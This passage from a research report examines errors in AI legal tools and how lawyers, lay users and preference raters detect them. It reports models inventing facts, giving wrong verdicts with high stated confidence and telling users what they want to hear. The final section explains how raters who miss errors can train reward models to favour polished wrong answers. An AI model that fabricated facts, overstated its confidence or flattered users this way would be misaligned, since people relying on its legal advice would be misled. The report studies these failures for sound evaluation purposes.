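The models detected contradictions more reliably than missing support. On average, they classified 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the claims that the decision did not address. Llama 3.3 classified almost half of the unaddressed claims as supported. The models did worst on claims that the decision discussed an earlier case when it never mentioned that case. They classified only 72% of these correctly on average, which is worrying because a reader could check these claims with a text search.

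Some of the models' mistakes are debatable. One claim was that an appeal concerned a driver who left the scene of an accident that injured someone. The decision cited the traffic law only by number, so the benchmark treats the claim as unsupported. Most models accepted it, presumably because of what they had learned in training about that law. The claim was accurate, and a lawyer might accept it too, but a model that fills gaps this way can also accept a false claim when what it learned is wrong.

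A second model is a better check when the models can read the decision than when they answer from memory. In the Colombian study, models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer. But when models had the decision in front of them, only 75 of the 3,396 claims (2.2%) were misjudged by five or more of the seven models.

### When none of the candidates is right

A checker also has to recognise when a search has failed to find the right authority. When Demir removed the correct holding from some of his multiple-choice items, even the best text-generating model chose a wrong one 38% of the time.

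He also tested four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, was the most cautious of the four. It chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the items where the right one was missing. But it also chose no holding in 26.2% of the items that included the right one, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8%.

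Jev's caution helped little overall. Demir's figures imply that it gave a wrong holding in about 18% of all items, versus about 19% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the generative models. Jev did better when the right holding was missing but chose wrongly more often when that holding was present. It also declined to answer about 800 more items that had a correct answer.

Demir got better results by accepting Gemini's answer only when another decision model, Perplexity's pplx-decider, chose the same option, and sending the other items to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%, or about one extra lookup for each wrong citation avoided. The test covers only one way for authority to be missing and leaves out cases that a later court overruled or that never existed.

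## Finding the errors that take legal training to see

A citation can mislead even when a database confirms the case, page number and quoted words. The court may have decided something other than what the citation is used to support, or a later court may have changed the law. It may seem that only a lawyer can catch such errors.

Magesh and colleagues printed 20 wrong answers from the commercial tools and explained what was wrong with each, so that assumption can be tested. In 17 of the 20, a reader could find the mistake by opening a source that the answer named or described. Finding the mistake in the other three requires some knowledge of later decisions, of how courts rank, or of law that the answer did not mention.

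The researchers picked these answers as illustrations, and flat contradictions make better illustrations than subtle gaps, so 17 in 20 is not an estimate for legal errors in general. In their analysis of causes, an inapplicable authority, such as an overruled case or one from the wrong jurisdiction, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. Together, these were about 40 of the 134 hallucinated answers, or 30%. Finding many of these errors probably takes more than a careful reading of the cited page.

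### Sources that contradict the answer

*Robers v. United States* concerned how much a man convicted of mortgage fraud had to repay the banks. The law let him subtract any part of the property he had already returned. Westlaw's tool produced the claim that *Robers* established that a lender that receives the collateral (here, the houses that secured the loans) has received part of the loan money back. The Supreme Court had held the opposite, explaining on the fourth page of its decision that "the property" refers to the property the banks lost "and not to the collateral". A checker needs to know what collateral is and read four pages to notice the error.

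*Bragg v. Linden Research* was a dispute over the online game Second Life. According to Westlaw's tool, the court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game. The cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, Linden, which ran the game. A search of the opinion for "full intellectual property protection" would find the phrase and seem to confirm the tool's answer. The checker has to read the whole sentence to see whose position it describes.

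Appeal decisions can mislead readers in a similar way, because they usually describe the lower court's ruling before deciding whether to uphold it. In *Doo v. Packwood*, a California trial court had refused to enforce an agreement that barred a grocery store from a building. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, an Alaska trial court had ruled out damages for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis when there was no physical injury. Westlaw's tool presented both trial court rulings as the outcome, but the higher courts had reversed them. The *Doo* decision starts on page 752 and the reversal is on pages 756 and 759, so a reader who stopped after the first few pages could easily miss it.

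Language models make this mistake in other legal systems too. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test based on Korean court work, includes a case in which the Supreme Court held a mortgage contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions. The court rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court.

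The error involving *Byrd v. State* is harder to spot because the answer accurately described a law that the legislature had passed. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd* in describing a new Missouri law that made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state land a misdemeanour. The answer omitted that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that 2023 decision. A reader who opened *Byrd* just to confirm the law's wording would find it in the court's statement of the facts, and would have to read on to the outcome to learn that the law was no longer in force.

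Lexis+ AI made a related mistake about police searches in California. It answered that when a driver cannot produce identification, officers may search the places in the car where a wallet might be. It relied on *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A reader could find the error by opening *Lopez*, but not by checking only *Lopez* in a citator, because the overturned case is *Arturo D.*

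An answer can also add a condition that the law does not contain. Ask Practical Law AI was right that people can sue the federal government over certain deliberate wrongs by law enforcement officers, but it limited this to officers who were searching, seizing evidence or making arrests. The article it cited explains that the officer need not have been doing any of those things. Someone assaulted by a federal prison guard might wrongly conclude from the answer that they had no claim.

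None of these mistakes requires a law degree to find. A patient reader could catch nearly all of them by asking whose position the passage describes and how the case ended. Some are even easier to catch. For example, Westlaw's tool stated that the Supreme Court's decision in *Reid v. Fargo* does not mention an earlier case, *The Hesper*, but searching the decision for "Hesper" would show that it does.

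A non-lawyer would probably miss some errors even with the source open. Lexis+ AI cited a Nevada trial court's decision for the rule that appeals courts may change an award of legal fees as long as they give reasons. The decision sets out how trial courts decide whether to award fees. A reader who did not know that trial and appeals courts apply different standards might see a rule about fees and think it supported the claim.

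Correcting an error can also take more knowledge than noticing it. Westlaw's tool generated the false claim that *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* recognised a federal sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3583, as unconstitutional. A reader can see on the third page of the opinion that the court rejected that argument. But the opinion also discusses *Haymond*, in which the Supreme Court found one application of one subsection unconstitutional, with the justices split four to one to four. Working out what *Haymond* means for a particular defendant requires a lawyer.

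### Later decisions and the rank of courts

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both presented the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022. The mistake was much easier to catch in Ask Practical Law AI's answer, which cited three articles that all discuss *Casey*'s reversal. One has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title, so a reader could have become suspicious without opening any of them.

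The Lexis+ AI answer, with its link to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, was harder to catch. Magesh and colleagues note that LexisNexis's own citator, Shepard's, showed a positive symbol next to *Reynolds*, so even a reader who checked the case there would have found nothing wrong. The reader had to notice that the rule came from *Casey* and then look up *Casey*. A non-lawyer can learn to trace a rule to its origin, but has to know that this is necessary. Many people would have known about *Dobbs* from the news, but they wouldn't have that help with less famous law.

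A warning symbol needs interpretation too. A red flag in Westlaw's citator means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the answer cites it for. Someone has to read the later decision to see whether it affects that point. This is manageable when the later court plainly rejects a rule, but hard when it only narrows the rule or leaves part of it standing.

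Sometimes a court overrules itself within the same case. Federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three judges, but a larger group of the court's judges can rehear a case "en banc". *Washington Legal Foundation v. Legal Foundation of Washington* concerned trust accounts where lawyers pool clients' money and the interest goes to charity. According to Westlaw's tool, the Ninth Circuit held that this use of the interest was a "per se" taking of the clients' property, meaning a taking regardless of the circumstances. A panel had held this, but the en banc court overruled the panel and weighed the circumstances.

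Both decisions have the same case name and come from the same court. A reader who opened the panel's opinion would find support for the answer. A citator should show the later decision, but the reader would still need to know that an en banc ruling displaces a panel's.

Some errors about the rank of courts are visible in the citations. When asked about employees who say their employer punished them for taking family or medical leave, Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what the employee must prove. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.*, 88 F.4th 879, for the stricter standard and two rulings from 2019 and 2020 for a looser one. *Lapham* is the Eleventh Circuit's own decision, and it controls. The other two citations contain "U.S. Dist.", which marks them as trial court rulings. An employee who believed the answer might overestimate her chance of winning. Anyone who knows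 that trial courts must follow the appeals court above them could have caught the error.

Another of Westlaw's errors is obvious to anyone who knows the basic hierarchy of courts. The tool stated that a Nebraska case, *Davis v. State*, had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can reverse such a decision. A reader who didn't know this could still catch the error by searching *Davis* for "Millbrook", which the Nebraska court never mentioned.

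Citators only help if the reader knows which case to look up. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. In an answer about the "equity clean-up" doctrine, it stated the general rule properly and then added an exception with no citation. The exception's wording came from a decision that Missouri's Supreme Court had overruled on the same issue, and that decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out cases with a red flag. If so, some of the least reliable statements were also the hardest to check. An uncited exception in an answer that otherwise gives citations is therefore a reason for caution.

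*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) suggests that it is risky to ask a language model whether a case has been overruled. Readers might do so because Shepard's and Westlaw's KeyCite, which track this, are commercial products. In one task, models read an opinion that overruled at least one earlier case and had to identify what it had overruled. They often found only one of several overruled cases or named a case that the opinion merely mentioned, and sometimes they named a case that did not appear in the opinion. Newer models may do better, but a reader should still confirm the answer in the opinion.

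The date of the check also matters. In spring 2024, Ask Practical Law AI answered that the law could bar people under domestic violence restraining orders from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. The answer was wrong when the researchers tested it. The article it cited explained that the Fifth Circuit had held the federal ban on these people possessing guns unconstitutional in *United States v. Rahimi*. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, so a checker who later relied on an old copy of the article would have marked a correct answer as false.

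### What an answer leaves out

All the checks so far start from something in the answer, but an omission leaves the reader with no citation to open and no sentence to compare with a source.

Any careful reader can still catch some omissions by opening the rule that the answer cites. Ask Practical Law AI was given a question about dying declarations, which are statements people make when they believe they are about to die. Its answer cited the right federal rule of evidence, 804(b)(2), and explained that lawyers commonly use it in homicide prosecutions, but added that the rule could in theory apply to any case. The text of the rule limits it to homicide prosecutions and civil cases, so it would not cover a robbery prosecution.

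Missing law is harder to find when it is in a different document. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets people sue over certain unwanted calls. Lexis+ AI answered that only state courts could hear these private lawsuits. In *Mims v. Arrow Financial Services* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal courts could hear them too. A reader who opened the 1991 Act would not find this later decision. An annotated edition of the statute, which lists the main cases on each section, might lead a determined non-lawyer to *Mims*, but only if they already suspected that a court had interpreted the Act differently.

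An answer can also leave out something essential even when every statement in it is true. Suppose a passenger in Roberto Mata's position asks whether he can sue an airline for an injury on an international flight. A chatbot could accurately explain the airline's liability and cite the Montreal Convention but omit the two-year time limit for suing. Checking each statement would not reveal the omission, and the passenger might lose his claim by waiting too long.

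Magesh and colleagues would not have counted such an answer as a hallucination, because they labelled a response correct if its content was right, even if it did not fully address the question. This was a reasonable way to measure false statements, but their hallucination rates therefore leave out many harmful omissions.

Other studies have tried to identify omissions directly. *PLawBench* (2026), which tests practical work in Chinese law, examined 200 low-scoring case analyses. The models often left out facts that affected the legal outcome, including dates, amounts and who had done what. GPT-5.2 frequently missed important legal provisions or cited the wrong version. Models also mixed old law with new and confused general rules with the special rules that override them. Because the sample included only low-scoring answers, it shows the types of omission but not how common they are overall.

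In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) sorted legal errors into 19 types, including missed exceptions, wrong deadlines and wrong courts. They tested 18 AI agents on Chinese law. When the agents answered objective questions correctly, their work still contained at least one substantive legal error 68% of the time on average. The lowest rate for any agent was 61%.

Those rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The researchers kept an objective question only if six other models had failed it on every attempt, and a language model judged the errors. Some of the errors were in the agents' intermediate work, which a user might never see. But the result shows that a correct conclusion is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

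Zhou and colleagues also measured which errors occur together, using a ratio called lift:

lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

P(A) is the share of attempts with error A, P(B) is the share with error B, and P(A and B) is the share with both. If the errors are unrelated, the lift is 1. The lift for a wrong deadline and a wrong route for appealing or seeking a remedy was 2.82, so an attempt with a wrong deadline was nearly three times as likely as the average attempt to also give the wrong route. A reader who finds a wrong deadline should double-check what the answer says to file and where.

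An answer can omit the legal issue that decides the case. One bar exam question in Magesh and colleagues' test asked whether a court should dismiss a wrongful death suit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss, including ones from bankruptcy and patent cases. But the correct answer depended on negligence, meaning whether the airline had failed to take reasonable care. Someone could check every sentence about motions to dismiss and still miss that the answer was about the wrong area of law. Law schools train students to identify the issue first because the choice of rule depends on it.

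A lawyer has an advantage because she can think through the problem before reading the answer. She might expect to see a time limit, an exception for government defendants and a leading case, and notice if one is missing. Non-lawyers can do some of this by asking which state or country's law applies, what the deadline is, what exceptions exist and whether the law has changed. These questions can reveal an omission, but a non-lawyer may have no way to tell whether the list is complete.

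Lawyers also give incomplete answers. The practising lawyers in the Vals AI study left out exceptions that the AI products included, and the government lawyers who compiled the official answers on unemployment insurance missed some provisions. The best person to find an omission is a lawyer who works in the relevant field, preferably one with time to research the question independently.

### The same errors in newer systems

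The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested are more than two years old, but users of later versions describe similar mistakes. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* reports on interviews with 17 people who work in public defence, held between March 2025 and March 2026. More than half described the output of current AI tools as unhelpful or unreliable for their work.

One defender asked about the standard for declaring a mistrial because of something that happened after the trial. The tool returned a case in which the defendant's first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision concerned a later trial and the mistrial was not at issue. As with the error about *Bragg*, a word search would not catch this one, because the opinion does mention a mistrial, so the checker has to work out what question the court was deciding.

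Participants also found that the tools handled settled rules better than the facts of particular cases. One called the analysis superficial and "very literal-minded", and had found that a tool could define the words in a set of facts but not judge how much the facts mattered as evidence. A non-lawyer would have trouble noticing this weakness, because every definition might be right.

The interviews are better evidence about the types of error than about their frequency. Most participants had not used AI professionally, and people with strong views may have been more likely to volunteer. Some had also found the tools useful. One asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code and got a wrong answer at first, but found the right one fairly quickly by asking follow-up questions.

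*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings, including GPT-5.5, on problems drawn from real Chinese court judgments. Each model received a short set of facts and had to argue for or against the court's handling of one issue. It was not allowed to search for law or add facts. The researchers found that weak answers usually had plenty of legal vocabulary and cited plausible rules in fluent prose, but relied on a rule that was too broad, skipped a condition or added facts.

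In one problem, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B had to defend a court's refusal to order a second expert assessment in a medical negligence case. It wrote that the original assessors were properly qualified and had reviewed all the outpatient and emergency records and the heart tracings. None of this was in the facts it had received. The answer scored four out of four for the relevance of its legal sources and three for its argument, but only one for following the instructions and staying within the facts.

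Legal training helps little with this kind of error. A lawyer who had not seen the original facts might find the argument persuasive, but a patient who knew what the assessors had examined could spot the invention at once. Anyone with the transcript could likewise have checked the made-up trial testimony in Stephen Aarons's brief.

An answer can also leave out conditions that the law requires. In a problem about damages, a version of Gemini 3 Flash cited suitable law and gave a plausible discussion. But it did not properly address whether the defendant had caused the harm, what share of the liability the defendant bore, or which losses counted. It went from general rules to a conclusion without connecting the rules to the facts. To notice this, a reader has to know what a claimant must prove and check that the answer addresses each element.

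The models scored lowest on choosing relevant law, averaging 66.9 out of 100, compared with 72.6 for quality of argument and 79.3 for following the instructions and facts. About 38% of the answers got two points or fewer out of four for their legal sources. In one answer about a contract dispute, Cohere's Command R+ relied on generic or outdated law and added an unsupported requirement about after-sales service.

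The strongest models did much better. GPT-5.5 on its high setting scored 98.7 for following the instructions and facts and 85.6 for relevant sources. Those scores may be too high, because a version of GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and its grades for individual answers agreed only weakly with lawyers' grades. The models also had to cite law from memory, so the test does not measure how often a tool with a search function would make these errors.

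Giving a model the right law seems to help it choose sources more than it helps it apply them. In the Japanese bar exam study, Choi and colleagues analysed experts' comments on 104 of the 189 answers. The experts noted missing or wrong statutes in 11 of 32 answers when the models received example answers, and in 6 of 36 when the models also received the text of the relevant statutes. The share of answers criticised for applying the law weakly to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36. The numbers are small, but they suggest that better search will leave many of the errors that are hardest for non-lawyers to see.

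### Which errors need a lawyer

Non-lawyers can find some of these errors. Anyone who reads well and has enough time can learn from the opinion itself that a court reversed a ruling, struck down a law or was only quoting a company. A lawyer will usually be faster and less likely to misread the opinion. With a short lesson on how courts rank and access to a citator, non-lawyers can find more of the errors.

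The argument for using a lawyer is stronger for errors that remain after someone has read every cited source. These include a missing authority, the wrong legal issue and a rule not properly applied to the facts. A lawyer may also have to decide how much of a case is still good law when a later court has rejected only part of it.

The table assumes a reader who can get hold of the sources and is willing to open them.

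| Type of error | Example | Check that finds it | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of the holding | *Robers* | Read the cited page and the outcome | A patient non-lawyer |
| A party's or lower court's position credited to the court | *Bragg*, *Doo* | Identify whose position it is, then read the outcome | A patient non-lawyer |
| A law cited from the decision that struck it down | *Byrd* | Read how the case ended | A patient non-lawyer |
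| An overruled case presented as good law | *Arturo D.* | Read the later case, or look up every case the answer relies on in a citator | A non-lawyer if the overruling is complete, a lawyer if it is partial |
| An overruled rule cited through a case that still stands | *Casey*, cited through *Reynolds* | Trace the rule to its origin and check that case in a citator | A lawyer, or a non-lawyer who has learned to trace rules |
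| A panel decision that the full court replaced | *Washington Legal Foundation* | Check the case's later history in a citator | A non-lawyer who has a citator and knows what "en banc" means |
| Lower court rulings treated as equal to a controlling decision | *Lapham* | Compare the courts and dates in the citations | A non-lawyer who knows how courts rank |
| Added facts | The medical assessment in *LEGALSCOPE* | Compare the answer with the case record | Anyone who knows the facts |
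| A missing limit in the rule that the answer names | Dying declarations | Read the whole rule | A patient non-lawyer |
| A missing deadline, exception or controlling case from another source | *Mims* | Research the question independently | A lawyer who knows the field |
| The wrong legal issue | The plane crash question | Identify the issue from the facts before reading the answer | A lawyer |
| A rule not properly applied to the facts | The damages problem in *LEGALSCOPE* | Match each legal condition to the facts | A lawyer |

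## How non-lawyers judge legal answers

A patient reader with no legal training could catch many of these errors by opening the sources. Most people who use chatbots for legal problems don't mention checking them. They seem to judge an answer by how it reads and whether they feel able to act on it. Researchers know more about how confident people feel acting on these answers than about how many errors they miss.

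### Three experiments on willingness to act

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, tested whether people in the UK would rather act on legal advice from a language model or from a lawyer. They prepared 18 short questions on traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum for UK legal advice. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers answered the questions in their own fields without seeing the model's answers. The researchers asked for brief advice and cut passages where the lawyers repeated the facts.

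In the first two experiments, each participant read all 18 questions, half with the model's advice and half with a lawyer's. They rated whether they "would feel confident acting on the advice" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings.

| Experiment | Source shown | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
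| 1 | Yes | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2 | No | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were more willing to act on the model's advice in both experiments. The differences were statistically significant but small, about half a point and a quarter of a point, and people were fairly willing to act on either kind of advice.

With the source shown, the remaining difference was not significant. There is only weak evidence that people trust lawyers more once they know who is writing. The Bayes factor for the claim that showing the source changed the difference was about 1.6. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and a value of 1 favours neither.

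In the third experiment, another 110 people rated the same texts from 1 (definitely written by a model) to 6 (definitely written by a lawyer). Given one text of each kind, a typical participant would have given the lawyer's text the higher rating about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Why the model's advice may have scored higher

The model's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170, so people were not simply favoring longer answers. The model's answers were also harder to read. They averaged 72 ("very difficult") on Lix, a readability score based on sentence length and the share of long words, while the lawyers' answers averaged 57 ("difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality.

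They also point to tone, since lawyers tend to hedge and models often sound confident. One question came from a tenant whose landlord had allowed a dog and later invoked a "no pets" clause. The lawyer warned that the tenant's first argument was "a hard argument to make". The model wrote that landlords "must also act reasonably and fairly towards tenants", which a worried tenant would probably prefer to hear.

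The experiments did not vary length, complexity or tone separately, so they cannot show which of these mattered. Participants may also have been influenced by phrases such as "As a lawyer", which began three of the model's 18 answers and which the researchers removed only for the third experiment. In the three pairs of answers that the paper prints in full, all three of the model's answers recommend getting professional help or contacting a housing charity, but only one of the lawyers' does. Some participants who felt confident acting on the model's advice may just have meant that they would call a solicitor.

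### A wrong section number

The main limit of these experiments is that they measured willingness to act on advice, not the ability to detect errors in it. Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether any of the advice was correct. Preferring the model's advice did no harm if it was as good as the lawyers'.

At least one of the model's answers contained an error that a reader could have found. The question was about a neighbour who had repeatedly failed to get permission to replace their house and now seemed about to knock it down "accidentally" with a rented digger. The lawyer cited section 57 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, which requires planning permission for development, including demolition. The model cited "Section 196" of the same Act, "which prohibits such actions in conservation areas without consent".

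On the UK's official legislation site, section 196 is headed *Further provisions as to references and appeals to the Secretary of State* (2014) and deals with appeals to a government minister. The demolition offence is in section 196D, under *Part VII Enforcement*. It covers only conservation areas in England, and the question did not mention a conservation area. The model's word "consent" may also be out of date. England replaced conservation area consent with a requirement for planning permission in October 2013, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Abolition of conservation area consent*.

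A lay reader could have caught the wrong section number by opening section 196. Planning Portal's *Planning permission for relevant demolition in a conservation area*, a guide for people applying for permission, gives the correct one. The failure to mention the conservation area is harder to notice, because the reader has to realise that the offence depends on it. Hardly anyone without knowledge of planning law would question the word "consent". Participants had little chance to check any of this, as half of them finished the first experiment in under 15 minutes, or less than 45 seconds per case.

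The wrong section number might not matter much to someone who just phoned the council, but another of the model's answers could have done more harm. When a homeowner wrote that the council had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on plain timber, the model advised complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, except in places such as conservation areas or at listed buildings. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who trusted the model might have given up the metal fence unnecessarily. Each participant saw only one answer to each question, so none of them could notice the conflict. A preference rater would see both answers but would still have to work out which was right.

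### How people say they check

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) examines 153 Reddit posts in which people described using a chatbot for their own legal problem. Only 17.3% of the posts mentioned checking the output independently, for example against an official source, with a professional or with another model. Fifteen people compared several chatbots, which is a weak check because models often share the same mistakes. In 30 cases, people asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while they could still change course.

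Most posts mentioned neither kind of check. Some people may have checked without saying so, so the figures probably understate the amount of checking. Owens and colleagues explain that checking is hard for this group because judging whether advice is legally correct takes the expertise they went to the chatbot for. They can still judge whether the advice sounds like a lawyer's, gives specifics and reassures them. They can also check a court address without legal training, but they need a reason to doubt it first. One user relied on an address that the chatbot had made up and nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant.

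### Who notices the errors

Few researchers, if any, have planted known errors in legal answers and counted how many lay people, law students and lawyers found them. The closest evidence comes from studies with other aims.

In LSJ's *The siren's song of GenAI*, Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, describes training his students to verify a model's output before they used it in an assignment on self-driving cars. He then examined the work of 28 students who agreed to take part. Invented sources were rare, but students more often cited real sources for claims those sources did not support. One wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. In the source, that figure applied only to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city.

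Alimardani himself missed several such errors at first, and found them only by spending several hours on each assignment comparing every claim with its source. He suggests that people start out cautious but check less as they come to trust the polished text, which he calls "verification drift". His study had no comparison group, so ordinary haste could also explain the missed errors.

Polished writing can mislead specialists too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models write judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. None was at once consistent, logically sound and based on the right law, but even to the expert jury they looked formally correct at first glance. Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* also found misleading summaries harder to detect than obvious citation errors.

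Specialists notice omissions as well as false statements. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four attorneys each reviewed ten chatbot conversations in their own fields. Their main complaints were about facts the chatbots never asked for and options they left out. One personal injury lawyer noted that chatbots did not ask people in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to "just focus on broken bones".

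Some users also asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their home. Four chatbots, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested ways to halt it, such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney objected that it was most important to understand the owner's finances and whether a delay would help, for instance by giving them time to sell the house for more. A homeowner might well have been satisfied, because the chatbots had answered the question as asked. But Escher and colleagues had no lay reviewers to compare with the attorneys. The attorneys had also read the original court cases and seen the researchers' labels.

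### Confident errors

People can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to decide what to check. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three chatbots 60 scenarios, mostly on Indian contract law, and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They then counted the wrong verdicts with a score of at least 9.

| Chatbot | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with confidence of 9 or more | Share of all 60 cases |
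|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% |

Meta AI gave high confidence scores to all of its wrong verdicts. Perplexity once invented a seven-day notice period where the statute requires at least 30 days. The instructions told the chatbots to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have raised their confidence scores.

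John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. About 82% knew that submitting invented cases could have contempt-of-court consequences, but 71% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, and 53% cross-checked its output only "sometimes". Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated how often they checked citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 among those who had never come across one.

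The researchers suggest that bad experiences may teach students to check. The reverse is also plausible, since students who check more will find more fabrications, and some of the 80 who reported none may have missed them. The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't measure how many errors students would catch.

### The facts people leave out

Non-lawyers may also miss errors because they don't know which facts matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with 16 Chinese undergraduates, eight of them law students. The participants read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether their claims would succeed. Each participant did this for 50 cases. Legal experts had marked two key details in each case.

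The students without legal training included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for the law students, although their messages were only slightly shorter. They left out both details in 79 of 400 messages, while the law students left out both in 24. The pilot had only eight people per group, and remembering a stranger's case differs from describing your own. It also measured what people reported, not which errors they found.

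The models seldom pointed out that something was missing. Three of them, including GPT-5.4, did so in only 4% to 7% of their replies to the incomplete messages, and predicted the outcome outright in 34% to 41%. In one example, a person wanted 4,500 yuan for cornstalks that a woman had taken from their field. The two had earlier signed a settlement, but the person did not mention whether it gave her the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her". Someone who did not realise that the settlement mattered would have no reason to doubt that answer.

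In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that people without lawyers are both the most likely to provoke errors from language models and the least able to detect them. They have some evidence that these people provoke errors. Judges and court clerks report that pro se litigants omit important facts or bury them in long narratives. When Lou and Shin added typos or irrelevant sentences to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions, three small OpenAI models generally did worse. They did not test people's ability to detect errors, but they reason that an answer seems more credible when it confirms a mistaken belief the person already had.

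One of the traffic questions in the UK experiments fits their argument. A user asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o's answer used that name and described what the supposed law prohibited. The lawyer assumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained that instead. A user who gets the name wrong is unlikely to notice when the model repeats it.

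### Clarity, tone and usefulness

Lawyers have no special authority on whether a reader understands an answer, can bear its tone or would use it. In 77% of the posts that Owens and colleagues studied, people had used a chatbot to draft letters or other documents, and several most valued the professional structure and tone. One landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving such a letter. People dealing with domestic violence used chatbots to write "emotionally neutral, legally useful messages".

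Professional rules also require lawyers to let clients decide the goals of a case, as Escher and colleagues note. A homeowner who knows her options is the best judge of whether to fight for the house or sell it. A lawyer may prefer a more thorough answer that the homeowner would never finish reading.

Readers can find an answer clear without understanding the law. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly assigned criminal justice undergraduates to read either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, then asked them all the same questions. The students who read the summary could not answer correctly or fully, because it left out nuances of the case. A better test of clarity would be to ask readers what they would do next and compare their replies with what the law requires.

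Usefulness can also depend on who receives the document. In the Reddit posts, people reported a favourable outcome in nine of the 18 disputes where the other person had no lawyer, but in only eight of the 31 where the other person had one. The numbers are small and self-reported, and people with lawyers have other advantages too. Still, a landlord's lawyer is more likely than a landlord to notice that a letter cites the wrong law.

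## What preference training learns when raters miss legal errors

When a preference rater misses an error in a legal answer, the mistake goes into the data that developers use to train the next model, whereas an error missed by a lay reader usually harms only that reader's own case. How much damage the mistake does in training depends on how often raters notice errors and on what else the developers reward.

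### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the question, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards, or scores, that the reward model gives the two answers. The sigmoid function σ turns the difference z between the scores into a probability, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, its chance is 95%.

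During training, developers adjust the reward model to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Preference training fits scores to answers by minimizing a loss, which is large when the answer the rater rejected scores higher than the one the rater chose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this method needs only rankings, not absolute scores. It also needs no information about the law. If raters choose one kind of answer 56% of the time, the best-fitting scores put it ahead by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points, whether or not it is correct.

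### A plain correct answer against a polished wrong one

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a legal question. One is correct but plain, and warns that the outcome is uncertain. The other is fluent and confident, and cites a real case for something the court did not hold. The rater notices the error with probability *d* and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise she picks the polished answer with probability *q*. The correct answer wins with probability

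*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)

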